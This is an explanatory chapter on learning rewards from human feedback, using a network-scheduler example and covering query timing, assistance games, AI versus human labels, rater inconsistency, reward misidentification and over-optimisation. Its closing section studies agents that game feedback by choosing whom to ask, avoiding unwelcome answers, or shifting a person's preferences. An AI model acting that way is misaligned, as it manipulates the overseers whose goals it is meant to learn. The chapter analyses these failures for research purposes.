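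The agent in these experiments sees the reward immediately and only for its latest action. A scheduler instead has to ask about recorded runs, so the value of a question is calculated only over the periods after the reply arrives.

### When to stop asking

A simple stopping rule does exist if the program values information for its own sake. In the study that compared information gain with volume removal, Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a score of

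information gain − cost

and proved that the program should stop exactly when the best available question scores below zero. The proof relies on diminishing returns. On average, a question tells the program no more after other answers than it would tell it now. So if no question is worth its cost today, no longer series of questions is worth its total cost either.

Suppose a question costs 0.15 bits and "A or B?" is the only one available. It is worth 0.18 bits at the start, so the program asks it. Repeating it would yield only 0.13 or 0.14 bits, depending on the first answer, so the program stops. A question's value measured in reward doesn't diminish like this, because one more answer can be worth nothing while two are worth having. Bıyık and colleagues' rule therefore loses nothing by looking only one question ahead, but an agent that maximises reward can lose reward by doing so.

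The cost has to be in bits, which is a disadvantage because it is hard to say how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the base cost so that questions would tend to stop once the learned weights had levelled off. They lowered it for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, because people may find those easier to interpret. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped the questions close to the best moment in every environment. This shows that the rule works once someone has chosen a sensible cost, but it doesn't show how to choose one for real people.

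Another approach is to watch the agent's progress and ask for help when it stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their version SPARQ. The agent asks for help when its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. A fixed budget limits the total number of questions, and a waiting period after each one prevents bursts of questions.

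SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. When the agent asked for help, it received a correct action, not information about the goal. The last column deducts 0.05 for each question.

| When the agent asks | Success rate | Share of budget used | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
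| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

SPARQ needed about half as many questions as constant asking, but asking at random needed slightly fewer than SPARQ and gave a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks, but they tested only this one. They also name fatigue as a reason to ask less, although every question in the experiment had the same low cost, and at that cost constant asking gave the best return.

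A deeper problem with using SPARQ to learn a goal is that it assumes somebody has already defined success, because it measures progress by the task's reward or by the distance to the cube. A scheduler that trains on the hurried engineer's reward would make steady progress towards run A, so nothing would prompt it to ask, even though the operator prefers run B.

### Asking as one action among others

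The methods so far treat asking as a separate activity with its own rule. An *assistance game* instead treats the person and the agent as two players who share one reward function, which only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work by Fern and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In each time step, both players act and both receive

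R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the agent's action and θ stands for whatever defines the goal. In the scheduler example, θ would be the weights. The agent begins with probabilities for different values of θ and revises them as it sees what the person does. It chooses actions that maximise the expected total reward, given that it will know more later.

A question is an action that leads the person to reveal something about θ. Asking takes time, so the agent asks when it expects the answer to improve its later actions by more than that time is worth. In principle, the agent needs no separate rule for choosing questions or deciding when to stop asking.

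Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that it is better for a single agent to both learn the reward and act on it than to give these tasks to separate modules. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached to ask whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, ask about the filling when Alice comes home, and then finish the pie. An agent can only plan this way if it takes into account that it will learn more about the goal later. With separate modules, the acting module has only the current estimate of the reward, so it can't plan around a future answer.

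Similarly, while the operator is asleep, a network agent could run B, record a few simulated runs of A for comparison, and put off any change that would be hard to reverse. In the morning, it could show the operator both.

The argument is strongest against a system that finishes learning the reward before it starts to act. The query loop described earlier avoids part of the problem by mixing asking with acting, but its policy still trains on the current reward estimate as if no further answers were coming. Simulations in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) also favour assistance over learning a reward and then automating the task. The standard version of the paper's assistance method only makes recommendations and leaves the decisions to the person, so some of its advantage may come from the person's judgement.

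Assistance also depends on an accurate model of how the person behaves. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a person who was still finding out which options they liked. An assistant that assumed the person already knew could leave them worse off than having no assistant. The same risk applies to operators who change their minds once they see a scheduler at work.

### An assistant that builds houses

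For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal took too much computation in anything larger. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the approach up to a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

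PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction:

1. A neural network watches the game so far and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next.
2. A search algorithm, adapted from the one that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and pick a good one.
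3. The network trains on the results, and the process repeats.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistants with a simulated person based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. With one such simulated person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The simulated person needed 200 building actions alone and 158 with AssistanceZero's help. With a more realistic simulated person, an assistant that imitated a human expert saved about four actions out of 245, while AssistanceZero saved about 66.

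Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an experienced human player. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

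This assistant cannot ask questions in words because it can only move, place blocks and break them. It learns from what the person was going to do anyway, which takes no extra effort, and from corrections, which take an action or two. The study therefore supports the theory's claim that an agent can learn while helping, but does not test whether such an agent would choose good moments to interrupt someone. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that a language model trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but they have not yet built one.

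In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that the same two players play repeatedly.

### Can an AI judge answer instead?

Asking a language model is cheaper than asking people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), human labels for hate speech cost about 8 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The saving depends on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, each example cost $0.36 to label with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 with a model that researchers run themselves. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, so GPT-5.2 Pro saved little.

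In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared how much human and AI feedback the same budget buys. They trained three small language models to give helpful answers and to summarise text, using comparisons made either by people or by an AI judge. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, based on a 2022 project. A synthetic comparison cost 1 to 2 cents, including generating the text. A budget of $1,000 would therefore buy 769 human comparisons or, for the helpfulness task, about 98,000 synthetic ones.

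Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. Results from human data kept improving as spending increased. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but they never caught up on summaries. Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally worked no better than using the better kind alone.

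These results are weaker evidence about judgement than they seem. A language model also wrote the responses in the synthetic data, and the models trained directly on the preferred ones, so some of the advantage may come from better examples to imitate. Another AI judge scored the results, and it may share preferences with the AI that supplied the labels. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring judge against two of the researchers on 50 examples per task. The judge agreed with the researchers 66–78% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries.

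Human answers can still be worth paying for. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found GPT-4o significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses to questions about images or video, though that model is now old. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million pairs without careful selection brought almost no improvement. Human work went into only a few percent of the final data but accounted for most of the gains.

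An AI judge can apply a standard that most people share, such as whether a summary is accurate. But when the goal depends on one person's preferences, such as how a particular operator weighs throughput against delay, somebody has to specify those preferences.

Suppose an AI judge compares A and B using the middle weighting, (0.5, 0.5), with β = 5. It picks B 56% of the time whatever the operator wants, so its answers contain no information about the operator. The scheduler's expected reward stays at 0.65, even with a million free answers.

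The answers do harm if the scheduler treats them as the operator's. After enough of them, it will assign almost all probability to the middle weighting, and the calculated value of asking the operator will fall to nearly zero. If the operator's true weighting is (0.8, 0.2), the scheduler will keep running B for a reward of 0.56, when a few answers from the operator could have led it to run A for a reward of 0.78.

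A transcript of an interview with the operator would help the AI judge, but only with preferences the interview revealed. It is safer for the judge to reject runs that any operator would reject, such as those that drop emergency calls, and for the operator to be asked only about the trade-offs.

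## How reliable are the answers, and what follows when the agent misreads them?

Even the operator's own answers contain mistakes. To estimate how many, researchers often show the same pair to two people and count how often they choose the same option. Two people who answered at random would agree half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the people who supplied the training comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

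How often people agree depends on how hard the options are to compare. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed a pair, they agreed about 95% of the time.

If two people want the same thing and each independently picks the better option with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% implies that p is about 0.84, so roughly one answer in six is wrong. But people who never make mistakes and want different things could also agree 73% of the time.

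Asking one person the same question twice helps to separate these explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Because they could also answer "about the same", random choices would have matched less than half the time. The sample is small and the task differs from InstructGPT's, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between people arises because individuals are inconsistent in their own judgments.

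In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found more extreme cases in two existing datasets of ratings. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and that of a reworded version at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers express no preference, because people reply to be cooperative even when they have no opinion.

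Such inconsistency doesn't always average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from the harm dataset, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters had judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. This gap may partly reflect how people use the scale, since someone who rates almost everything 100 counts as both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

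Repeating questions takes time, and people may remember their earlier answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a check that doesn't require repeating questions. An operator who prefers run A to B, B to C, and C to A must have made a mistake or changed their mind.

### Rewards for what the agent should do next

People may also answer a different question from the one the program assumes. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), in which 18 people trained a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to an object in the kitchen. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them as a judgement of what had just happened.

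Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing useful with it yet, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people were trying to tell the robot what to pick up next. On average, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive, and most people favoured positive rewards even early on, when the robot was doing badly. They gave rewards more often once they could see the robot improving, although this kind of algorithm benefits more from early rewards.

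All but one participant still managed to teach the task, though an algorithm that takes such rewards literally can learn to stand in front of the bowl. Steady praise creates the same danger as the positive numbers that kept P25's agent at the water in Hungry Thirsty. Comparisons avoid both problems because people don't set the size or timing of the reward. But comparisons still require a model of how people choose, and that model can be wrong.

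### One slip, read too confidently

In the scheduler example, the program assumed a rationality coefficient of β = 5. Suppose it instead assumes β = 20, under which the operator hardly ever picks the worse run. The table shows how much this changes what the program infers from a single answer of "B".

| Candidate weights | Before the answer | After "B", with β = 5 | After "B", with β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
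| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Suppose the operator's true weights are (0.8, 0.2) and their true β is 5, so they pick B by mistake 25% of the time. If the program also uses β = 5, two correct answers after a mistake raise the probability of the true weights to 52%. If it uses β = 20, two correct answers raise it to only 18%, and it takes four to pass 50%. Setting β too low limits the damage from a mistake, but the program learns less from each answer. With β = 1, the answer "B" lowers the probability of (0.8, 0.2) only from 33% to 29%.

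People's mistakes may also follow a pattern that no value of β describes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people who were irrational in various known ways, and found that using the wrong model of the person damaged the learned reward far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see the large one further away. A program that uses the standard choice model will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

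### Do people judge the outcome or the decisions?

The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They call this shortfall *regret*. If nothing happens by chance,

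regret of a clip = best return possible from its start − (reward during the clip + best return possible from its end)

Suppose a scheduler clip begins with short queues, and the best policy could earn 300 from there. The scheduler serves only the near phone and earns 10, but leaves a queue from which the best policy could earn only 280 more. Its regret is 300 − (10 + 280) = 10. A second clip of the same length begins with a long queue, from which the best policy could earn 270. The scheduler earns only 2 while it clears the queue, but the best policy could earn 268 afterwards, so the regret is zero. Someone who adds up rewards will prefer the first clip, while someone who judges by regret will prefer the second, because the scheduler dealt with the queue as well as possible.

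Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game, so that the researchers knew the true rewards, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual answer, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing, so neither model predicts individual answers well.

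Both models led to near-optimal policies with many comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with few. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, but a network operator may not know how quickly a scheduler could have cleared a queue.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program interprets their answers as summed reward. In a task without chance, the program would ideally learn, for each step,

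reward + best return possible afterwards − best return possible before

This is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with the best possible return from each state as the potential. Such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the mistake is harmless in principle.

The summed-reward model has another weakness. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any answer about clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal of a task that has an end. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a target. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the target. In their delivery game, the summed-reward model failed badly until the researchers corrected for this. A scheduler that runs continuously doesn't have this problem, because no policy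 can make its task last longer.

### Can people learn to answer as the model assumes?

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They were trying to change how people chose without changing what people wanted.

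Displaying each clip's regret or summed reward next to it brought people's answers closer to the corresponding model, but a program can only display these numbers if it already knows the reward. In the same game, with ten people in each group, teaching people to work out one of the numbers themselves also brought their answers closer to the corresponding model. Only the regret training led to better learned rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement from summed-reward training to the difficulty of identifying the reward with the summed-reward model.

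In another test, people learned the method in the delivery game and then compared clips from a different game about a spaceship. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired them out. People without any training already answered more in line with regret, so regret training also had less room to improve the answers.

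Rewording the question takes the least effort. Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted their answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one model significantly shifted answers towards another. An operator would therefore need to test instructions with real people before relying on them.

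Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small but especially unfavourable errors in the agent's model of a person can make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. Under assumptions that they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people lead to better rewards.

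The reward difference inferred from the Bradley–Terry formula is most sensitive to changes in how often people pick an option when they pick it almost every time. With β = 5, an operator who picks B 99% of the time must value it 0.92 more than A, and one who picks it 99.9% of the time must value it 1.38 more. A change of the same size from 50% to 50.9% moves the inferred difference by only 0.007. Misclicks on obvious pairs can therefore distort the reward more than misclicks on close ones. Christiano and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

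### When people want different things

Suppose two operators train one scheduler. The operator of a stadium network wants throughput and has weights of (0.8, 0.2). The operator of a hospital network wants low delay and has weights of (0.2, 0.8). When the program asks "A or B?", the stadium operator picks B 25% of the time and the hospital operator picks it 83% of the time. In their pooled answers, B is picked 54% of the time, almost the same as the 56% expected from a single person with weights of (0.5, 0.5). A program that ignores who gave each answer will learn roughly equal weights, which neither operator holds.

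The table adds an invented behaviour, E, which scores 0.7 on throughput and 0.65 on delay.

| Behaviour | Stadium operator | Hospital operator | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.78** | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.56 | **0.74** | 0.65 |
| E | 0.69 | 0.66 | **0.675** |

The agent will learn E, although it is neither operator's first choice. If one policy has to serve both networks, E is a reasonable compromise, because it gives the two operators a higher total reward than A or B. But if each network can have its own policy, both operators do worse than they need to. Further answers to the same question would only increase the agent's confidence in weights that neither operator holds.

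Some apparent disagreement comes from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal the misunderstanding. This calls for a clearer question rather than a separate reward model for each rater. Raters' standards can also drift as they work through many examples, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this.

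### What it costs to tell people apart

The most direct remedy is to learn a separate reward for each person. Park and Collins do this for wearable devices and estimate each user's β at the same time, which requires an assumption about the likely size of the rewards. The program has to start from the beginning with every new user. The researchers allow two minutes per question, so 200 questions would take each user nearly seven hours. A hundred network operators would each have to answer their own set.

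Researchers can reduce the number of questions each person must answer by sharing most of the model between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 821 usable judgements from 87 people, fewer than ten each on average. It fitted one set of weights for everybody, using features that measured how each answer used that person's memories. When preferences were clear, the model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people outside the training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model judge. A new user therefore doesn't have to answer any questions first. A network version could similarly take the type of site as an input and give a hospital and a stadium different rewards, but two hospital operators with different priorities would still get the same one.

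Other methods assume that there is a right answer and estimate how often each person finds it. Suppose one engineer is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the reliable engineer picks A and the others pick B, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1

so the program should side with the minority. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotators' reliability and uses it to infer the underlying labels.

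Measuring reliability this way usually requires several people to judge the same pairs, which leaves fewer answers for new pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the same number of answers covered only a third as many pairs. The program may also mistake an unusual preference for incompetence. If most operators want throughput, the hospital operator will look unreliable, and the program will give that operator's answers less weight.

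*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) instead has each participant judge the same 20 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those who repeat their choices more often. The hospital operator would keep their influence under this method, though each participant has to give 20 extra answers. But somebody who always clicks the same button would also look perfectly reliable.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A reward model can learn the wrong goal even when every answer is correct. It may rely on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data, an error called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this error *reward confusion* when it occurs in reward learning.

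Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied reward misidentification in three simulated robot tasks. A simulated teacher supplied 52,326 comparisons for each task. The researchers tested the reward model on new pairs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
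|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the person's face from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which from the front means getting closer. But the signed distance becomes negative on the far side of the mouth, so the agent earned even more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. The new test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so testing on them couldn't reveal the mistake.

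The learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so reinforcement learning wasn't at fault. When a simulated teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, the resulting policies were much worse, even though the reward model still predicted new answers well. Missing information did even more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4%. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.

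A scheduler could fail in a similar way. In records from a well-run cell, short queues usually go with good service. A reward model that receives data on queue lengths but not lost packets could learn to reward short queues themselves, and the agent could then shorten them by dropping packets.

### How far can an agent optimise a learned reward?

Training on an imperfect reward usually helps at first and does harm only when it goes too far. Training too far is called *over-optimisation*, and the planning algorithm that made Jade's videos stall is an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. A large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each, and tracked its score on the gold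 model.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two policies choose identically and grows as their choices differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true gain followed one of two formulas:

- d × (a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, in which the program generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward
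- d × (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Here a measures how much early optimisation helps, and b measures how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that benefit. Each method has its own values of a and b. For example, if best-of-n sampling has a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is a divergence of d² = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero, so the policy is no better than before training, although its learned reward may still be rising.

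Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

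Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data allows more movement, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

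In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this formula fitted the peak gains closely, even when random errors had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than their exact form. The answers again came from a large reward model rather than people. Aouad and colleagues fixed the pairs in advance and left adaptive questions to future work. An agent that chooses its own questions might learn more from the same number of answers.

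### Do the remedies work?

If errors appear where the policy has moved beyond the behaviour people compared, the program can ask people to compare examples of the new behaviour. This kept Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent from playing endless rallies. Tien and colleagues tried it on a reward model that was already flawed. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, added comparisons involving those runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted answers well, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe the test as preliminary, and continuing to train the old reward model may have preserved some of its mistakes, but the result shows that new comparisons do not always fix the problem.

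An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for behaviour that several reward models score differently. Suppose three networks score a strange run at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, and run B at 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64. The strange run has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65, but a cautious program that uses the lowest score will choose B. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such pessimistic scoring or ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The penalty only works if the networks' scores differ. In the feeding task, networks trained on the same runs could all have learned the signed distance, and all would then have given high scores to moving the spoon behind the head.

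Developers can also limit how far the policy moves by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak in true score, but at any given divergence that score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues estimated the divergence with a network that distinguished familiar behaviour from new behaviour. The agent learned to exploit errors in that network as well, and performance got worse.

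A limit therefore helps most when somebody knows where the peak is. An operator could look for it by saving the scheduler at intervals during training, comparing runs from successive versions, and stopping when the newer version no longer wins. The program would have to leave these comparisons out of the reward model's training data to keep them an independent check.

Finally, the program can let people say they can't tell which option is better, so they don't have to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change its results dramatically. But "I can't tell" and "they are equally good" mean different things. If the operator finds A and B equally good, the program learns that the weight on throughput must be about 0.56, whereas it learns nothing about the weights if the operator can't judge the recordings. Christiano and colleagues therefore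 treated the two answers differently.

People may overuse ties or skips. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of visual quality, annotators called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Skipping can also leave a systematic gap in the answers. One of Tien and colleagues' simulated teachers skipped every pair in which both runs were bad. The reward model predicted the remaining answers at least as well as one trained on perfect answers to all the pairs, but the resulting policy was far worse. Similarly, an operator who skips a comparison because both runs are terrible gives the scheduler no way to learn which failure to avoid first.

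## Can the feedback be manipulated?

The errors described so far were accidental, made by people trying to say what they wanted. Feedback can also be wrong because someone benefits from the error, or because training rewards the agent for causing it. An agent can learn to behave in ways that attract favourable answers. A person whose answers shape a shared policy can exaggerate their preferences, and an outsider can tamper with the stored comparisons.

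### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who adopts banking, the easier goal, earns 10 points, while one who adopts medicine earns 1. A child who knows this and wants the most points will ask the mother, and so controls the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

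The scheduler could do the same with the stadium and hospital operators. Suppose it adopts the weights of whichever operator it asks. It can score 0.78 per period by running A under the stadium operator's weights, but at most 0.74 under the hospital operator's, by running B. If it plans for the highest final score, it will ask the stadium operator, even if it is scheduling for a hospital.

Such an agent chooses its policy to maximise

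sum over histories h of P(h | policy) × [sum over reward functions R of P(R | h) × R(h)]

A history h is everything the agent does and observes, R(h) is the total reward that reward function R assigns to h, and P(R | h) is the probability that the agent ends up with R as its goal after h. The policy affects both the agent's behaviour and the reward function used to score it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. The process here is riggable because the expected weight on throughput is 0.8 if the agent asks one operator and 0.2 if it asks the other.

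In an *uninfluenceable* process, the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can't change, and answers are evidence about those facts. Learning by Bayes' rule is uninfluenceable when there is one operator with fixed weights and the program models their answers correctly. For example, suppose the expected weight on throughput is 0.5 before the question "A or B?". There is a 55% chance that the operator answers "B", which lowers the weight to 0.39, and a 45% chance that they answer "A", which raises it to 0.63. The average of these results, weighted by their chances, is still 0.5, so the agent can't expect any question to push the estimate in a direction of its choice.

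Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that changes its goal to making the other side win. Pressing the switch doesn't change the average goal, because the agent still has a 50% chance of wanting white to win and a 50% chance of wanting black to win. But the agent will press it, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

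### Avoiding an unwelcome answer

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Agents lost 0.1 points per step. The researchers defined the mother's answer as the correct one. A standard agent adopted the first answer it received, while a "counterfactual" agent pursued the goal the mother would name if asked.

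| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from either parent, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but the money doesn't count in full until it hears her say it. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its score. Until it asks, its goal gives equal weight to banker and doctor, so it values the money at 5 points. The value of a question, as calculated earlier for the scheduler, is never negative, but that calculation assumes that the agent can't change the goal by not asking.

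The counterfactual method works for other learning processes too. For instance, a designer could tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so would not help it learn what the person would have written.

The designer has to settle in advance what counts as asking and whose answers matter. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The operator loses something by settling this in advance, because one reason to ask during training is that people discover what they want by watching the agent. An agent that must follow what the operator would have said without its influence can't learn from that discovery.

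The query loop described at the start has a weaker form of the problem. It selects queries for informative answers rather than favourable ones, and it trains the policy on the current reward estimate, which the policy does not plan to change. But training strengthens whatever behaviour people approve of, so an agent can learn behaviour that misleads them without planning to.

### When the agent changes what people want

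An operator's weights may not stay fixed while the agent learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can change a person's preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If the system maximizes the sum of these ratings, it breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. By Bob's original preferences, three steps would score −300.

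A network agent could have the same incentive. If it persuaded the hospital operator to adopt the stadium operator's weights, it could switch from B to A and raise its reward from 0.74 to 0.78. But the service's score under the hospital operator's original weights would fall to 0.42.

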